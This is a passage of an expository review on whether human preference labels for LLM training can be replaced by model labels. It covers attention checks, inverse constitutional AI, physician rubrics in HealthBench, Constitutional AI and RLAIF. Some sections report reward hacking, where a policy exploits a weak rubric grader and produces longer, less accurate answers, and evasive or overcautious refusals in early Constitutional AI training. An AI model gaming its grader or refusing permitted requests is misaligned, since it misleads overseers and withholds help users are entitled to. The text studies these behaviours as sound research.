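Here p is the probability that a fully attentive annotator would choose the better answer. An annotator who pays attention 70% of the time would choose it 78% of the time on a clear pair with p = 0.90, a drop of 12 percentage points. On a close call with p = 0.55, the same annotator would choose it 53.5% of the time, a drop of only 1.5 points. Because clear pairs reveal inattention much faster, the researchers recommend golden questions with very certain answers. The questions should also look like ordinary ones, because annotators who recognize a check can save their effort for it. In experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks that instruct people to pick a particular option.

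Checking more labels has limited value because annotators adjust their effort to the contract. The developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of labels checked. Increasing n from 100 to 400 would cut the loss by slightly more than half.

Golden questions mostly test labor. Someone who reads carefully enough to reject an obviously bad answer may still guess when two good answers have different strengths. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that annotators give every pair equal attention. Wu also found that wrong labels do the most damage on close calls. A model could pass most golden questions too, so passing them does not show that a person adds anything a model lacks.

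*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators the same pair of answers again to check whether they make the same choice. This avoids punishing annotators for unusual tastes, as checks by experts might. However, sincere annotators often change their minds when the choice is close, and an annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

Another option is to ask annotators for their reasons. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The page did not show the two answers together,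 so people had to rely on memory, and some explanations still matched the original choice. A fluent reason is poor evidence that an annotator weighed the answers, though the original choices were not necessarily careless.

Models' reasons have a similar weakness. When Wu falsely told DeepSeek-R1 that it had picked the other answer, the model accepted this 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time if only its choice was.

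Attention checks are still common. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, uses labels that pass filters, including a question with a verifiable answer. When its researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched with a reliability above 0.96. This shows that the average is stable, but many individual labels could still be careless.

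Chatbot users are a cheaper source of labels, and they know what they meant by their own requests, but a company cannot give them golden questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time and a particular user does so 62%, that user's estimated attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.74 − 0.50), or 0.5. In simulations, they kept the 80% of users with the highest estimates and trained a language model on those users' choices with DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than without filtering.

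These users were simulated, and a reward model made the "attentive" choices, so the experiment could not include people who sincerely hold minority preferences. A real user who prefers the weaker model's short answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove that user's genuine preference.

### Annotators who use chatbots

An annotator can also hand the whole task to a chatbot, so that the developer unknowingly pays for an AI label instead of a human one. Skywork's annotators could use AI assistants openly as long as they made the final decision. Hidden use is more damaging, especially in a study of whether AI labels match human ones, because some of the "human" labels may come from a model.

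Most evidence on how often crowdworkers use language models concerns written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. The true share may be higher, since the others may have missed such answers or not looked for them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and 34% of Prolific participants in another study admitted using them for open-ended questions.

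Among the 44 who had noticed AI use, the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, with 64% mentioning each. Researchers who took precautions mostly relied on warnings and attention checks, although a chatbot can pass many of these checks. Preference labels provide even less evidence of AI use, because annotators click on an answer instead of writing text whose style can be examined.

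Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for information that annotators share with each other but not with a model. They collect a model's labels and take only the pairs to which it gave the same label. They then compare how often two annotators agree on the same pair with how often their labels match across different pairs:

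score = agreement on the same pair − agreement across different pairs

Suppose the model prefers answer B in a set of pairs. Two careful annotators each choose A in 20% of the pairs, and both choose A in 12%. They therefore both choose B in 72% and agree on 84%. Their labels for different pairs would match 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time, so the score is 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16. An annotator who copies the model always chooses B, which matches a careful annotator's label 80% of the time whether the labels are for the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero.

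The researchers tested the method on MultiPref by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The method separated cheats from the original annotators with an average AUROC of 0.85, while four other methods scored between 0.65 and 0.70. It works less well if the developer checks against a different model from the one the cheats used. Some of the original annotators may also have cheated, which the test could not account for.

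The same calculation helps test whether honest annotators add anything. Without controlling for GPT-4's labels, the researchers found that those labels shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other, which made GPT-4 look like a good replacement. After they controlled for a separate set of GPT-4's labels, however, two people's labels shared more information with each other than GPT-4's labels shared with a person's. The annotators were responding to something in the answers that GPT-4's labels did not capture. That could have been judgment, such as a shared sense of what makes an answer useful, or a shared weakness for confident or well-formatted answers. A newer model might capture more of it than GPT-4 did.

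## How much of the judgment written criteria can carry

If annotators respond to something a model's labels miss, a developer can try to put it into words. If a model given a short list of rules can reproduce the annotators' labels on new pairs, then the rules contain the annotators' judgment, and applying them is labor. If no list works, either the rules leave something out or the labels contain mistakes that no rule could predict. Some researchers extract rules from existing labels, and others ask experts to write the criteria first.

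### Extracting principles from labels

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges answers by written principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start from labeled preference pairs and look for a short list of principles, or "constitution", that lets a model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. Their procedure has five steps:

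1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups principles with similar numbers.
3. The procedure keeps one random principle from each group and drops the others as near-duplicates.
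4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it votes for the first answer, votes for the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The procedure discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that do not help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

A model judge then uses the list to label pairs that were not involved in creating it. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of the original labels that the judge matches.

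The method worked on artificial data. Findeis and colleagues made 30 pairs from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The extracted principles were often close to these rules, and a judge given the principles matched more labels than one that simply chose the "best" answer.

The researchers ran a harder test with human labels from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' general preferences. They therefore reversed all the labels and repeated the test. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles extracted from those labels.

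The list clearly gave the judge useful information. However, taking the opposite of GPT-4o's unaided choices would have matched about 73% of the reversed labels, more than the judge matched using the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same lists, so part of the rule was evidently in the model that read the list and not in the text.

### How a list leaves conflicts open

Suppose a list for the ibuprofen question contains three principles:

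1. Prefer the answer that is accurate about risks.
2. Prefer the answer in clearer language.
3. Prefer the shorter answer.

The first principle favors answer B. The other two favor answer A, which wrongly calls ibuprofen safe for everyone. A wins two to one if each principle gets one vote, but B wins if the first relevant principle on the list decides. Both procedures are consistent with the three principles, and nothing in the list favors either procedure. Under majority voting, the result also depends on how the principles are worded. A fourth principle against technical terms would give A another vote, even though it mostly repeats the second.

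A model judge that reads the whole list also has to settle such conflicts, but it does so without showing how. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of procedure matters. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (votes from chatbot users) and PRISM (conversations about social and ethical questions). They used six models with each dataset, for 18 combinations, and chose 30 principles for each combination.

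They also tested a refined way of generating principles. It drops candidates that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has a model rewrite borderline ones based on where they succeed and fail. The table shows the percentage of held-out labels each procedure matched. Guessing would match 50%.

| How the principles produce a label | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A model judge reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
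| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote chose the same answer in 73.4% of pairs. Refining the principles raised this to 78.4%. The two procedures were then almost equally accurate but still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them matches the label, so each must have been right on about half of those pairs. A developer comparing them on accuracy alone would see little difference, even though they produce noticeably different sets of labels.

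Refinement helped the majority vote by 3.9 points and the judge by only 1.0. Many refined principles contain exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the user asks for brevity. Writing down such an exception resolves a conflict that the judge would otherwise have to resolve, which may be why the open procedure nearly caught up.

Writing out every conflict between principles in advance is hard. A decision tree checks one principle at a time and branches on its vote. For 31 principles, a tree that always follows the first relevant principle needs at most 63 endpoints. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that reproduces a majority vote exactly needs at least 2¹⁵, or 32,768. That is too many for people to read, and a small tree has to ignore most of the principles on any given pair.

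Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they chose the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model applied the same principle twice, it chose the same answer 80.5% of the time. Inconsistency within a model therefore explains much, but not all, of the disagreement between models. Refinement barely changed how often different models agreed.

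A good match with the annotators' labels also doesn't identify their reasons. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each extracted principles from PRISM, and their lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels, respectively. DeepSeek's list favored answers that showed understanding of the user's concern and paid attention to relationships. GPT-4o mini's list favored practical advice about cash flow and answers that did not mention earlier recipe failures. The two lists would give readers quite different ideas of what the annotators valued.

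Newer models may apply principles more consistently than these did, but they can still only guess whether accuracy should outweigh clarity if nobody has decided.

### What a 65% match can mean

The refined principles left about a third of the labels unexplained. These labels can look the same but call for different responses from the developer. If an annotator chose the inaccurate ibuprofen answer, contrary to the list, they may have clicked the wrong button, and the developer should ignore the label as noise. They may have known that this user struggles with long texts, in which case the developer should give the model that missing context. Or they may believe that a warning doesn't protect people if nobody can understand it. That judgment is missing from the list, so the developer should add a principle for it.

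Noise also limits how accurate any reconstruction can be. Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose the more popular answer to a pair. Someone who always predicts that answer will match one annotator's label with probability p. Two annotators will match each other with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two annotators agree on 65% of pairs overall. If all pairs are equally contested, each annotator picks the more popular response about 77% of the time, so the best possible accuracy in predicting a label is also about 77%. But if 30% of pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are coin flips, the annotators still agree on 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% of pairs, and no method can predict more than 65% of labels.

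A judge that matches 65% of labels achieves a little over half of the possible improvement on guessing in the first case and all of it in the second. Clifford and colleagues do not compare their results with a human ceiling, so their figures cannot show how much judgment the principles missed.

The right comparison also depends on whether the target is one person's label or a majority vote. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, has five ratings per pair. It reports that an average designer matches the panel 74.1% of the time, so a model with 74% accuracy does about as well as an average designer.

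Even this benchmark overstates how well the designers agree. It is meant to compare one designer with the other four, but the formula takes the share of all five who voted with the majority, which is 60% for a 3–2 split. If each designer were compared with only the other four, the three in the majority would each face a 2–2 tie, and the two dissenters would each face a 3–1 majority against them. Counting a tie as half a match gives 30%. A model can also beat an individual designer without having better taste, because it can learn the average preference without picking up one person's mistakes.

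### Features that predict preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tests how close a few features with plain descriptions can come to predicting human labels as accurately as a reward model does. A reward model can learn patterns that nobody has named, so the paper uses its accuracy as a rough upper limit on how predictable the labels are.

Their method first converts each answer in a pair into an embedding and subtracts one from the other to represent how the answers differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it, for example as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results do not correlate with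 its values. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that annotators choose an answer, holding length constant.

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven preference datasets. On average, the features predicted choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. The features captured about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict in six datasets. Some of the strongest concepts are familiar, such as direct answers and formatting with headings and lists.

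The result covers only part of what annotators do. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The features therefore describe preferences about style, tone and content, and capture little of annotators' fact-checking. They also only correlate with annotators' choices and may not be the reasons for them. To check, the researchers compared the features with reasons that annotators had written for one dataset. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

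Some of the preferences in human feedback datasets would be harmful to train on. In Chatbot Arena, answers that refused the user's request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, the largest effect in that dataset. Many of the refused requests were for toxic content. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. A reward model trained on these preferences could penalize honest uncertainty.

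A rule can also fit the labels but give the wrong reason for them. In Community Alignment, the dataset from the five-country survey on chatbot values, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasized sustainability. Yet 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators apparently objected to irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to avoid environmental topics even when a user asks about them.

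To repair the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the preference against refusals was strongest. They then trained a small reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including math and instruction following, did not change significantly. They did not train a chatbot with this reward model, so its effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

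Users seem to have wanted those requests fulfilled, so the swapped labels were probably not mistakes. In Coyne's terms, the labels were evidence about opinion, and the researchers decided that safety mattered more. Models did the labor of finding the pattern and picking out the affected pairs, but deciding to overrule the users took judgment that the labels could not have supplied.

The method affects whether anyone can make such a decision. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena.

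### Criteria written by physicians

Principles extracted from labels can contain only what can be inferred from the labels. A pharmacist who knows about a rare drug interaction could write it down directly, even if it was never the deciding factor in a comparison. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a large test of having experts write criteria directly. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, with a separate rubric for each conversation.

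Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 8 points for warning about blood pressure and 3 for plain language, and subtract 10 for calling the drug safe for everyone. Answer A would score −7 and answer B would score 8. The points settle the conflict between accuracy and clarity that the list of three principles left unresolved.

A model then marks each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agree with each other, with a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

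Results from later comparisons are mixed. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with each other on the same data. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that used only 52 of the conversations, reports 0.667 to 0.674 for graders, below the physicians' 0.728. Overall, a model seems to apply these criteria roughly as well as another physician would.

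But that finding applies to a small part of HealthBench. The physicians' verdicts cover 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while most of the 48,000 criteria are specific to one conversation. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria, so a grader that does well on the general ones may still be unreliable on the rest.

The physicians themselves disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians to find out why. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

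Missing context explained a little of the disagreement. Other physicians had already marked which conversations were uncertain and why:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty in medical knowledge | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when medical knowledge was uncertain, perhaps because they agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left out information they needed. A model would lack the same information, so more detailed conversations might help both physicians and models. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

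The remaining disagreement could be noise or unstated judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas cannot separate the two, because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who reexamined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent on HealthBench, much of their disagreement would persist however well the criteria were written, but if they are consistent, it reflects standards that somebody could still write down. Asking the same physicians to grade some cases again would help show which is true.

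### Whether models can write the criteria

If a model can apply a rubric about as well as a physician can, the next task to consider automating is writing the rubric. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write two to ten yes-or-no checks for each of 1,147 comparisons. The experts saw the request but not the answers. They included requirements the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

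Model judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' rubrics than with rubrics they had written themselves. The judges checked explicit instructions well but often failed to work out the unstated ones. The comparisons were unusually hard, though, because the researchers favored pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was faulty. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini chose the better answer only 40.2% of the time, worse than guessing. The gap between the two kinds of rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

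A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric at all. In *C2* (2026), high-quality rubrics written by models raised the accuracy of two judges by 8.2 and 13.6 points, while low-quality ones lowered it by about 11 and 12 points. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics for medical questions captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria that people had included. Showing the models examples of human rubrics helped only modestly.

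Three months after *RubricBench* appeared, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reported an improved method for model-written rubrics that nearly closed the gap with human ones, reaching 82.8% accuracy compared with 83.1%. On these tasks, writing criteria has started to become labor rather than judgment. But people still supplied the labels that defined success, and a benchmark with a known correct choice cannot test whether a model would set a good standard where people have not yet chosen one.

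### Training on rubric scores

Training on rubric scores comes closer to the third test of replaceability, which looks at the language model that results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the following reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. In a second version, a model judge reads all the criteria, weighs them itself, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

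The researchers used this second version to compare rubrics from different sources. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, scoring its answers with the physicians' criteria.

| What the model judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
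| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics were no better for training than rubrics that a model derived from good answers. The 1.1-point difference in the model's favor is not good evidence that its rubrics are better, because an apparently similar setup scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. Reference answers made a larger difference, raising the score with model-written rubrics by 3.9 points. This suggests that experts can provide or approve a good answer and leave a model to turn it into criteria.

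Explicit weights did not help. Letting the judge weigh the criteria worked better overall than using a weighted sum, and removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues set the numerical weights by hand, with one value for each category, so better weights might have helped. But when a judge weighs the criteria, the trained model again learns preferences that nobody wrote down.

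GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test, so the trained model could have scored higher by exploiting the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is by training models on medical and science questions with two graders and having three stronger models check the results. GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

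With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Early in the medical training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the credits the grader gave for criteria it judged newly met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders' most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that mentioned that ibuprofen raises blood pressure but not that it weakens some blood-pressure drugs.

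Training with the weaker grader still raised the model's HealthBench score, but the score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of the gain. With the stronger grader, it rose until the end. *Autorubric* (2026) also found a limit to this kind of training. The average score on expert-written criteria rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the training prompts to 0.825 in the third, and then declined.

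Better grading cannot make up for missing criteria. Even with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in these datasets had positive weights, and many rewarded an answer for including something. A longer answer could therefore earn more points, and it often lost none for a false or irrelevant statement that no criterion covered.

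The judges without rubrics were also models, and may simply have favored shorter answers. Human experts would need to compare the answers to confirm that quality fell. The decline in factual correctness is still concerning, especially in medicine.

One remedy is to combine rubrics with other checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that scored closed questions against exact answers and open ones with rubrics, and got better results using both methods than either alone. Where no exact answer exists, a developer can add a criterion that penalizes false statements, and a model can apply it from then on. But first somebody has to read the trained model's answers without the rubric and notice what went wrong.

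## Training on AI labels in place of human ones

In the rubric experiments, a model scored the answers during training, and the main question was who should write the scoring criteria. Other researchers have had a model choose the better answer in each preference pair, as an annotator would, and then trained a chatbot on those choices. If that chatbot behaves as well as one trained on people's choices, the AI labels pass the third test of replaceability, and the annotators' work on those pairs was labor.

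### Constitutional AI

An early experiment at Anthropic replaced some human labels and kept others. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a chatbot that was helpful but would not assist with harmful requests. People supplied the labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, a model compared the answers using 16 principles that the researchers had written. The training had five steps:

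1. A model that had learned only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The same model criticized its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it. It did this four times for each prompt.
3. A pretrained model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A labeling model read one of the principles, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one.
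5. A reward model learned from these AI labels and the human helpfulness labels together, and reinforcement learning followed as usual.

The reward model's training data contained 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and the model that criticized and rewrote the answers had been trained on human helpfulness labels.

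Crowdworkers then talked with the finished chatbots and compared their answers. They judged the chatbot trained on AI labels to be less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the instructions had changed since people made the human labels. The original instructions asked only which answer was more or less harmful, so a flat "I can't answer that" often won. For the final comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues suspect that this change lowered the human-label chatbot's scores. The two chatbots also started reinforcement learning from different models. New human labels made under the new instructions might have closed the gap, but the researchers did not collect any.

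The experiment is better evidence about where the judgment came from. Bai and colleagues decided that evasive answers were a fault after seeing what the earlier labels had produced. They also noticed that too much training made the new chatbot harsh, or led it to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. A model applied the new wording to every pair of answers, but people had to read the chatbot's answers and decide what was wrong with them. The researchers had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

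### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison at Google. They took three public sets of human preference labels, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had a large version of the PaLM 2 language model label the same pairs. The model judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to reduce the effect of order. In 18% of pairs, the model chose the answer in the same position both times.

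For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators then ranked the resulting models' answers to new prompts or, for the harmless dialogue task, marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

| What evaluators judged | AI labels | Human labels |
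|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: preferred in a direct comparison | 50% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred in a direct comparison | 52% | 48% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers marked harmless | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. The other results are consistent with equal quality but do not prove it. With 500 comparisons, an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 54%. Evaluators may also have favored longer answers, and both kinds of training made summaries longer. When the researchers adjusted for length, the win rates over the starting model fell but remained close, at 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels.

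People made the final ratings, so the AI labels' 12-point lead in harmlessness does not show that PaLM 2 identifies harm better than people do. The evaluators may have applied a different standard from the crowdworkers who made the original labels, or those labels may have contained more mistakes than the AI labels. The measure also ignores helpfulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%. Lee and colleagues did not report how helpful the models in this part of the experiment were.

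These AI labels did worse on the second test of replaceability than on the third. Reward models trained on them predicted people's choices on new pairs less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 5.1 percentage points for summaries, 8.2 for helpful dialogue and 2.4 for harmless dialogue. Yet the resulting language models were about as good as those trained using human labels, or better. One reason may be that the labels on the new pairs came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model trained on human labels could learn those annotators' habits, which would raise its accuracy without making answers better for anyone else.

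Even a weak labeler was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched only 62.7% of the human labels for summaries, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped. Yet evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on its labels over the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model supplied the labels. Averaging over both orders probably canceled much of the position bias, and random errors do limited damage when there are many labels. The result also makes it less likely that the gains came only from transferring a large model's abilities to a small one.

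Adding AI labels to human ones did not help. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on both kinds of label to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels alone, the figure was 74%. When evaluators compared summaries from the two trained models directly, they had no clear preference. The AI labels may have repeated what the human labels already contained, or the 92,000 human comparisons may have been enough by themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest trying many more AI labels, which they estimated to cost $0.06 each at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

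### What the AI labeler had learned from people

The results for summaries and helpful dialogue suggest that Google did not need new human labels on those pairs. They don't show that training can do without human judgment, because PaLM 2, the model that labeled the pairs, was itself trained on human writing, which is full of opinions about what is clear, useful or cruel. It had also been trained to follow instructions, though not through reinforcement learning.

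The researchers put more judgment into the prompt. For summaries, they defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and explained that being understandable matters more than avoiding grammatical errors. A person had to set these standards, and the AI labeler only applied them.

Choosing the prompt also required human labels. Lee and colleagues tried about ten versions for each task, compared the resulting AI labels with people's labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, and used the version that matched best. The choice seems to have mattered, at least for summaries. The best prompt raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with it 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length. That is a large effect for a gain of 1.9 points, although it comes from only two trained models. The reward model behind the better summaries was less accurate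 at predicting people's choices (74.2% against 77.9%), so a developer who chose the prompt by reward model accuracy would have picked the worse one.

A developer who uses a commercial chatbot as the labeler today adds another source of human judgment, because companies train chatbots on people's comparisons. Some of the chatbot's labels may in effect repeat earlier annotators' decisions. This can be a sensible way to reuse their work, but it makes the origin of the standard hard to trace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preferences learned from AI labels no longer trace back to a sample of people, only to the model that produced the labels. That is a serious loss if the labels are supposed to be evidence about opinion, because the developer cannot say whose views they represent, as one could with a survey of 500 people.

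Human labels do not fully determine a reward model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value biases from the language models they are built on, and that preference training does not easily remove these biases, though enough preference data can reduce them. Comparing human labels with AI labels therefore partly means comparing two ways to adjust values that a model already has.

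Researchers could measure how much the labeler had learned from earlier annotators by varying its training while keeping the prompt and the pairs the same. One labeler would have only pretraining, another would also have learned to follow instructions, and a third would have gone through preference training. If only the third labeler's choices produced good chatbots, that success would depend heavily on earlier annotators' judgments. Bai and colleagues used both a pretrained labeler and one trained on human helpfulness labels, but the second also reasoned step by step before choosing, so their results cannot isolate the effect of its training.

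### Sending only suspect pairs to people

Later results for AI labels are mixed. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the opposite. It reports that basic training on AI labels made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. In the Skywork experiments, letting language models check pairs without human examples barely improved the reward model. Liu and colleagues note that many systems still use some human supervision to guide AI labeling.

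If people are to label only some of the pairs, a developer has to decide which ones. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a method that looks for the AI labels most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria for a good answer.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the answers in the same pairs.
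3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the answer it preferred, and ranks the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A difference near zero or below it makes the label suspect.
4. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences. People label a batch of the remaining suspect pairs.
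5. A new reward model learns from the human-checked pairs, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and from AI-labeled pairs with clearly positive differences. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The reward model can catch errors in its own training data because it learns patterns that many labels share. Suppose GPT-4o usually preferred accurate medical answers but chose the inaccurate answer A in the ibuprofen example. The reward model would probably score answer B higher, and the pair would go to a person. But if GPT-4o preferred clear answers to accurate ones throughout the data, the reward model would learn the same preference and the label would look safe. The method is much better at finding GPT-4o's inconsistent errors than its consistent ones. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the pairs that look safest, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data.

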